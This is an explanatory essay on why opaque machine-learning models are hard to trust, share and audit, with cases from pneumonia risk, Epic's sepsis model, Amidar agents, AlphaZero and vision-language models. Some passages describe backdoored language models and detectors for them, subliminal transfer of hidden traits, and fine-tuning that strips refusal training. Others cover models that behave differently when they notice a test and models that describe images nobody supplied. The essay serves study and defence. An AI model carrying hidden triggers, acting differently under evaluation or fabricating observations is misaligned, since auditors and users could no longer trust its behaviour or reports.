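A project in the mid-1990s had already run into a pattern of this kind while trying to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted risk factors. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

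The reason came from a less accurate model made of readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to send asthma patients home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

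Held-out accuracy could not have revealed this danger, because the pattern was also true of the held-out patients. A test at another hospital would have missed it too if doctors there treated asthma the same way. The rule becomes dangerous only when the model's output changes who receives care.

The team assumed that the neural network had also learnt that asthma lowered risk, and they knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learnt. Caruana and colleagues imagine, for example, that pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and that the network therefore rated pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had learnt the same pattern about asthma, but the team could find the weight for asthma in that model and change it.

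Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with one of the project's other datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features. They used a model of the form

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here E[*y*] is the predicted risk of death, *g* is a fixed function that converts it to a suitable scale, and β₀ is a baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Ten more terms cover pairs of features. A doctor can look at any term by itself and redraw it.

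This model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. In the earlier study, the neural network had beaten logistic regression on these data by about 0.02. These results therefore show little of DARPA's "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, although the inputs were named medical measurements rather than pixels.

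The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. Risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for a certain blood test, probably because doctors don't order it for people who seem healthy. A doctor who deletes or redraws such a term in the model has to rely on medical judgement, because the records can't show what would have happened to asthma patients without intensive care.

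### The game player that had memorised its moves

A team in DARPA's own programme, led by the company Charles River Analytics, encountered the problem while trying to explain the decisions of a reinforcement-learning agent in a video game. The team chose Amidar, a 1980s game that resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and scores by painting each segment for the first time, while five enemies patrol the lines. Contact with an enemy ends the game.

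The team trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the total future reward from each possible move and picks the move with the highest estimate. The agent consistently finished all or most of the first level. It seemed to dodge enemies, heading towards one and turning into a side street at the last moment.

Druce and colleagues wanted explanations based on "what if" questions, such as "The agent went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have carried straight on." But the agent's reactions to these imagined situations followed no consistent pattern. The team spent a long time looking for errors in their explanation software before suspecting the agent. Its score collapsed whenever they ran the game with fewer enemies or none, painted patches of the board in advance, or moved the player to another starting point.

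Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the underlying experiments. They built a copy of Amidar in which they could change one element at a time:

- remove between one and four enemies, or shift one enemy by up to 20 steps along its path
- add a new line segment, or paint between one and four segments in advance
- start the player somewhere else on the board

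In one example, painting a single segment in advance cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, even though it left less of the board to paint. Advance painting and new starting positions harmed the agent's performance the most. The agent often stood still until the game ended, sometimes without painting a single segment. It also consistently overestimated how much it would score in unfamiliar situations, so its estimates did not indicate that it would fail.

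To check whether the altered games were harder, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each version. The agent trained with segments painted in advance earned 77 per cent of the normal reward, and the one trained with changed starting positions earned 90 per cent, so difficulty does not explain the original agent's failure in those two versions. The agent trained without enemies earned only 14 per cent. The original agent's collapse without enemies is therefore weaker evidence about what it had learnt, although it looks the most striking because the game should be easier.

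In the standard game the player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so a memorised series of moves can look exactly like dodging. Druce and colleagues compared the agent to an actor who leaves the room because he is following a script, and who can't say what he would do in a scene outside it. They called the agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable" because it had learnt no general rule that could explain them.

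The team then tested whether other training algorithms would do better than DQN. They tried PPO, which adjusts the agent's policy directly, and MuZero, which learns to predict how the game will unfold and plans ahead. Agents trained with any of the three did well in their training environment and poorly after even subtle changes, but the degree of failure varied.

| Test | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
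| CoinRun, a game with many variants: new variants handled after training on 10,000 | 80% | 90% |
| CartPole, balancing a pole from unfamiliar positions: tests in which it stayed up for 500 steps | 82% | 92% |

MuZero needed too much compute to run on anything more complex than CartPole. The team set it to plan 50 steps ahead. It was the best of the three at keeping the pole up for 50 steps or fewer, but ranked second over 500 steps.

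More varied training also helped. Witty and colleagues trained an agent that began each game with 50 random moves, and it earned almost twice as much reward in the altered games. So the conclusion that there was nothing to explain applies to the agent it was drawn from and others like it, not to reinforcement learning in general. An operator could also benefit from knowing that an agent has memorised its moves, because such an agent is unsafe outside the conditions of its training. The team later built a causal explanation method and tested it with players of the strategy game StarCraft II.

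### Equally accurate models that fail differently

Training involves chance, so even one algorithm applied twice to the same data can produce models with different weaknesses. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that researchers usually published directions for making their models instead of the models themselves. Someone who follows those directions can end up with a different model.

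*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out performance. If those models behave differently in use, the developer can't use held-out accuracy to choose the better one.

This problem differs from the one in the hospital experiments. When a shortcut raises the score, as the mark does for the combined model in the two-hospital example, training should repeatedly produce models that use it, and the remedy is to change the data or the goal of training. The mark-only and lungs-only models both score 85 per cent. If the choice is between those two, chance differences in training may decide which one results, and a good model is available without any loss of accuracy.

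D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance events in training such as the starting values of the parameters. On the usual test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the usual test was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the altered images. When the brightness was changed instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the variation between copies depends heavily on how the images are altered.

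The same thing happened with a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. Ten copies differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the new one. In a similar test on skin conditions, accuracy for some skin types varied between copies more than overall accuracy did. That evidence was weaker, and the researchers called it exploratory.

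Language models that perform about equally well on a test can differ in how much they rely on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models did about equally well on the standard test. But when the researchers had them compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking", the similarity scores tracked the share of women in each occupation closely in some models and much less in others.

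These results limit what a developer can learn by examining one copy. If a company retrains its model with a new seed, held-out accuracy may stay the same while the shortcuts change, so earlier stress tests no longer count as evidence about the new model.

### Shortcuts in models from 2025 and 2026

The X-ray networks of 2018 and 2020 were image classifiers. Many newer medical systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. This gives them another possible shortcut, because they may be able to guess the answer from the question alone.

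In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy. Guessing alone would account for part of this. But the models often described images that nobody had supplied instead of saying that they were guessing. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess.

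Researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it beat all the leading models tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also produced explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own, describing features of X-rays it had never been given. A high score on a benchmark that can be passed without the images is poor evidence that a model can interpret them. But the result doesn't show that the leading models ignore an image when they have one.

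Choosing the questions more carefully reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. With the images removed, several models still scored well above the 20 per cent expected from chance. GPT-4o scored 3.4 per cent, mainly because it often refused to answer, which is the right response to a missing image.

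In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced images to test directly whether models rely on them. They asked eight systems with public parameters 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of the systems received only text, and one was a conventional image classifier. They kept each question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A perfect system would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

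LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question whatever the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 15 per cent of its correct answers when the right answer reversed and about 14 per cent when the right answer stayed the same, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the diagnosis. The image classifier and the other three vision-language models did use the image, but roughly half of their originally correct answers stayed the same when the right answer reversed. Not all of these unchanged answers come from shortcuts, because a system that uses the lungs but interprets them badly would also leave some answers unchanged.

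Overall accuracy did not show these differences. A text-only model scored 55.3 per cent, higher than LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B. It scored 91.8 per cent on a subset in which every patient had the condition in question, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent, while the systems scored between 50 and 73 per cent.

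The hospital shortcut also persists. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 large models for tissue images on samples from 34 medical centres. The internal representations of several models grouped images more by centre than by biology. That alone shows only that the models encode the centre. But when the researchers deliberately linked centre to diagnosis, models with easier access to such technical cues made more errors. The review also warns against removing every trace of the hospital or scanner. If one scanner serves the sickest patients, for example, removing its traces may also remove real information about the disease.

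Text-only models also learn shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examined grammatical patterns that appear often in training data on a particular subject. If most questions of a certain form concern geography, for instance, a model may treat the form as a sign of the subject and rely less on the words. In experiments with artificial data, three sizes of the language model OLMo-2 learnt such links and became worse at interpreting meaning. The paper also reports the same weakness in released versions of OLMo-2, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o.

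## Why an opaque model is hard to share

Sending someone a trained model is as easy as sending any other large file. But the recipient will use it on different patients or different roads, and needs some way of judging what it will do there. With some models, reading the model itself is a good start. A published equation for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might have this form:

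log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × temperature + β₂ × heart rate + β₃ × age

Here *p* is the patient's risk, and the paper prints the four values of β. A doctor in another country can check whether each weight makes sense and whether her clinic measures temperature the same way. If a weight reflects how one hospital treats its patients, as the weight for asthma did in the pneumonia project, she can change it. If the equation predicts too few cases at her hospital, she can recalibrate it by raising β₀ until the predicted total matches the real one.

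Even simple models need this kind of adjustment. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a simplified model for primary care and tests it on data from two Dutch hospitals. At the first, 163 of 440 patients had sepsis, 1.4 times as many as the model predicted. The AUC there was 0.80, so the model ranked patients fairly well and its main error was in the overall level of risk, which a new β₀ can correct. At the second hospital the AUC was 0.70. A new β₀ can't improve that, because it moves every patient's risk in the same direction and doesn't change their ranking.

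A recipient can recalibrate an opaque model too, since this takes only the model's outputs and a record of what happened to the patients. But if the model ranks patients poorly, the recipient needs to know which part of it fails locally, and a neural network's parameters don't show this. They also don't show whether someone has planted behaviour in the network, what the network reveals about its training data, or what it has learnt that people could use. The giver usually can't learn these things from the parameters either.

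### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, tested the model on patients from outside the developer's own data. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, "substantially worse" than Epic had reported. According to MedCity News (2021), the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients.

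Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and it wouldn't change the AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. The dispute over how to define sepsis matters more. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition, so part of the gap between their results comes from what each side counted as a case.

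The first Epic model was a form of logistic regression, so a doctor could have read it if Epic had published it. The obstacle was secrecy, so the case is weak evidence about models that nobody can read. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model may have done badly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards comes too late to help. Someone reading the equation could have questioned that predictor before any hospital used the model.

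Epic's second version, released in 2022, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so publishing it would help a reader much less than publishing the first. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. For each health system, they found the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

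| Health system | AUC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a reasonable guide. But the thresholds did not transfer between hospitals. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. Wong and colleagues compared the four systems and suspect that the model is better at predicting sepsis that starts outside hospital, and performs worse on the complicated patients at specialist centres. The study excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. These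 patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

Even a careful local test can produce different results depending on whether it counts patients or predictions. At Emory the AUC was 0.90 when each visit or stay counted once, but 0.76 when Wong and colleagues counted every prediction separately and checked whether sepsis followed later in the stay. The AUC also fell at the other three health systems. The second method is closer to the situation of a nurse who has to respond to a score at a particular moment, but many researchers test such models only patient by patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

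### Planted behaviour

A hospital that tests a model on enough local patients will probably notice poor performance, but it probably won't notice a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary test data almost never contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass every test the hospital runs.

In 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme on this problem. It concentrated on inspecting finished models, because many organisations get models from suppliers or public collections and can't see how they were trained.

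DARPA's XAI programme worked with TrojAI on image classifiers. According to Turek, as of September 2020 a person with an XAI tool performed better than "current automated systems alone". His slides give no scores for this comparison and credit the work to Carnegie Mellon University. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes a tool that matches the one in the slides. It alters images until their classification changes, then shows them to the user. If the classifier has a backdoor, the alterations often contain conspicuous patches of colour related to the trigger. The user can test a suspicious patch by pasting it onto other images and checking whether their classifications change too.

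Fifteen people with some knowledge of machine learning tried to identify which classifiers had backdoors. Those who used the tool were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who used a simpler version and 52 per cent, about chance, for those who used saliency maps. The test was small, with five people in each group, and fairly easy, since the classifiers came from TrojAI's practice round. It supports the tool's usefulness, but not Turek's claim that people with the tool beat automated detectors, because it didn't include a detector for comparison.

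*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes two main ways of finding backdoors automatically. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models, when the inspector has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate the backdoor. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

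In a competition on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from poisoned ones perfectly. When the evaluators tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the worst result was roughly at chance. Detectors also wrongly flagged clean models that had learnt shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, because an attacker can exploit a shortcut in much the same way as a backdoor. Finding a backdoor doesn't make the model safe to use, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

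They considered traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor. It relies partly on the tendency of poisoned models to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and described it as effective, with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it needs the model's files, so a customer with only black-box access can't use it.

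An outside test found little of the leakage that the scanner depends on. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short outputs from a model with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one output related to the backdoor. The test covered a single model, and the trigger was a manner of writing rather than a fixed phrase, so the result suggests a gap in the scanner's coverage more than a general failure.

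A recipient who already trusts an earlier version of the model can examine what has changed. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a script to summarise the difference between a small trusted model and each retrained copy on one page, mainly as lists of the words that the change affects most. A language model that read these pages flagged 40 of 47 copies with a backdoor that redirected web requests in generated code, and only 7 of 320 clean copies. But it found none of 48 backdoors when the retraining had used small add-on matrices, a common method called LoRA that needs little compute. Simply running both versions on six example tasks and comparing their preferred words worked at least as well, exposing 46 of the first 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 made with LoRA. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the method.

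### Training data inside the parameters

The leakage that helps Microsoft's scanner is an example of memorisation, where a model stores parts of its training data and can later reproduce them. Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its doctors' letters and wants to give the model to another hospital. It could search the letters for a patient's name, but it can't search the model's parameters in the same way. The sepsis equation carries hardly any of this risk, because four numbers fitted to thousands of patients can store almost nothing about any one patient's history.

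In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) addressed this problem in Opinion 28/2024. European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer has a strong reason to call a model anonymous. The EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that national authorities should decide case by case. A model has to satisfy two conditions:

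- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

Both conditions take account of all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the party responsible for the data must show evidence that the conditions are met, including evidence about attacks that try to reconstruct training data. A developer's failed attempt to extract data is some evidence, but a more skilled attacker might succeed.

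Sharing makes the conditions harder to meet. The law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* notes that the assessment should allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. Someone who has the parameters can try methods that are impossible through queries alone, and the developer can't take the file back if one of them works. The hospital might therefore be able to justify letting colleagues query its model, but not giving them a copy.

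### What AlphaZero knew about chess

Sometimes the recipient wants to learn what the model has learnt. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learnt chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Its parameters contain whatever it learnt, but a grandmaster can't study them as she would a chess book.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of this knowledge in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They looked for directions in the network's neuron activity that accompanied particular plans, favouring those that involved few neurons. They kept the directions that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that they could teach to another AI program. To check the method, they also applied it to known chess ideas. Shifting the network's activity slightly along the resulting directions improved its answers to puzzles on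 those ideas, so the directions affected its play.

The researchers had no names for the new concepts, so they taught them through examples. Four grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A correct answer meant the move AlphaZero had chosen. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

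| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one of the early puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The grandmaster who tried this puzzle chose a more natural bishop move and missed the idea. That player solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but two of the four new ones.

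The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it on a new puzzle afterwards. Still, the study is direct evidence that people can learn something from an opaque model that its developers did not build into it. The study required a research team, full access to the network and some of the world's best players, in a game where a stronger program can determine which move is better. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide to the agency's current research challenges, still lists extracting new concepts from scientific models as a research goal.

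### Traits that pass through numbers

Other models can pick up a model's traits far more easily, even when nobody intends it. Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that appear unrelated to it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
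2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, and it usually faded when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. In one setting, a student trained on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the instructions matched and in 13 per cent when the researchers removed them. The original model did so in 9 per cent.

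Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless found the effect after training all the parameters of a much smaller model. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting values, training data, sizes and designs. When teacher and student began as the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, by a median of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, two separate families of models, the figures were 14 per cent and 2.5 points.

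Part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies in the teacher's lists and generated new random lists that matched them. The new lists still passed on between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student acquires an internal direction like the one that produces the teacher's preference. Part of that direction is specific to the teacher's model, which would explain why unrelated models pick up less of the preference.

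This removes an apparent safeguard for someone who shares data instead of a model. Neither reading a list of numbers nor filtering it for mentions of cats reveals the preference. There are partial remedies. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that keeping the student close to its original behaviour early in training substantially reduces the transfer while preserving much of the intended learning. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its parameters alone. So researchers can sometimes read a model's parameters, at least when they know what kind of trait they are looking for.

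### Model cards, provenance records and local tests

Since recipients can rarely work out how a model behaves by inspecting it, they depend on documents and tests. A model card is a short document in which the developer describes a model's training data, intended uses and test results. It takes little effort to write, and the developer can use it to warn against obvious misuse, but it leaves out anything the developer chooses not to disclose or doesn't know about, such as an undiscovered shortcut or backdoor. A card for Epic's first sepsis model could also have reported Epic's results accurately and still misled a hospital that defined sepsis differently.

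Provenance records show where a model came from and who has changed it. DARPA's *AI Forge* treats complete records as an open research problem and suggests methods such as cryptographic signatures, secure registries, reproducible training, and tests that compare the behaviour of successive versions. A signature can prove that a file is the one the supplier released, but not that the supplier's data were clean. Provenance also becomes harder to establish as AI agents write code and produce training data for other models.

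Documents and inspection work better together. Bulut's reviewer received a short statement of what each retrained copy was supposed to do. When the statement said the redirect was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 copies it had been examining for backdoors. Without such a statement, the recipient may see that a model sends requests to a new address but be unable to tell whether the supplier was asked to set this up.

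Local testing is the best substitute for judging where a model will work, because it measures the model's performance on the recipient's own cases. Wong and colleagues recommend it for every hospital that adopts the Epic model. But it takes time and reliable records of outcomes, and hospitals have to repeat it when the model or the patients change. It also misses triggers that don't occur in the test data. Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on data and provenance with testing before use and monitoring afterwards, since no single safeguard is enough.

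People share millions of opaque models anyway, and many recipients find them useful. People can use a model without understanding it, particularly where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. Publishing the parameters also lets outsiders run scanners that they couldn't run on a closed model. But widespread use is poor evidence that recipients know what they have received. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model.

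## Why an opaque model is hard to audit

An auditor has to reach a conclusion that others, such as regulators, courts or customers, will rely on, whereas a hospital testing a model for its own use can stop using it if the results disappoint. Some audit requirements are much easier to check than others.

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans and requires that no more than 5 per cent of approved borrowers default. The model's outputs are good evidence about whether it meets this requirement, because an auditor can count the defaults. They are much weaker evidence about whether the model meets a requirement not to use applicants' race, because that concerns the reasons for its outputs. They are also much weaker evidence about whether a chatbot built on the model will never reveal one customer's data to another, because a leak may happen once in millions of conversations or not at all.

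To check whether the model uses race, the auditor can submit the same application twice and change only the applicant's stated race. If the answer changes, the model uses race. If it stays the same, the model may still infer race from other details, such as the address, and the auditor has to think of each one in advance. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased.

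### What a clean test run shows

Rare failures raise a statistical problem. If a model fails on a share *p* of all inputs, the chance that it passes *n* randomly chosen tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

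| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 300 times a day. A single failure among them would raise the upper limit on daily failures from 300 to about 470.

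The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If 1 per cent of real uses are of a kind missing from the tests, the bound doesn't cover those 10,000 uses a day, and the model could fail on every one. An attacker who plants a backdoor creates this situation deliberately. The bound also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models often consider that they are being tested.

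Auditors can look for failures deliberately instead of sampling at random, and a skilled search may find in an hour what random tests would miss for years. But if the search finds nothing, the 3/*n* formula doesn't apply, because the inputs weren't sampled at random. Casper and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can only query a model can show that it has failures but can't guarantee that it has none without further assumptions.

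### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues distinguish five kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor sends | Measure performance and find examples of failure |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Search for failures more efficiently |
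| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy its parameters | Do almost everything that full access allows |
| White-box | The parameters, the neuron activity and the ability to retrain the model | Mount stronger attacks, test what the model represents and look for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace problems to their source and judge the developer's decisions |

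White-box access lets an auditor search for failures faster. With the cat model's parameters, an auditor can calculate how a slight change in each of the 10,000 pixels would affect the output, then change all the pixels at once in the direction most likely to cause an error. Someone with only black-box access has to estimate these effects from many queries, or develop the attack on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models.

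Retraining can reveal abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that refusal training. An auditor who tests only whether the model refuses such requests will underestimate what outsiders could make it do if they are able to retrain it.

Internal access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues consider an auditor checking whether a language model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen. With access to the neuron activity, the auditor can train a classifier to tell conservative from liberal users based on that activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't adjust its answers.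 This is stronger evidence than the conversations, but it isn't conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed. Success wouldn't prove that the model adjusts its answers either, because it may encode the information without using it.

An auditor cannot learn everything about how a model was made by querying it or inspecting its parameters. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that earlier users had overlooked. An auditor who knows who labelled the training data can test for the biases those people were likely to introduce. Knowing which tests the developer has run helps the auditor choose different ones.

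*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Documents describe a system in general, whereas queries provide evidence about the particular system under audit. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model and carry less risk of leaks. This position is compatible with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient*, which concerns what a rigorous audit needs rather than the minimum. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a model behaves in practice, which does not hold if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

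Developers fear that giving auditors deeper access will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers or work in secure rooms on its premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities, and to financial auditors, who work under strict confidentiality rules. They also say employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because companies regularly recruit AI researchers from their competitors. Even with remote access, an auditor who receives certain combinations of parameters and neuron activity might be able to reconstruct the model's parameters.

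An explanation supplied with a model is no substitute for access, because a developer can make explanations that mislead an auditor.

### COMPAS, a secret formula

COMPAS is a commercial system that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. US judges use such scores when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and probation. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, and reported that the system was biased against black defendants.

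ProPublica made separate claims about COMPAS's errors and about what influenced its scores. It reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of the white ones. It also fitted its own statistical model to the scores and found that race still made a difference after allowing for age, criminal history and other factors.

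Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) disputed the second claim in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. ProPublica had assumed that the score changes linearly with age, but the three researchers plotted the scores and found a curve. After subtracting their estimate of this curve, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

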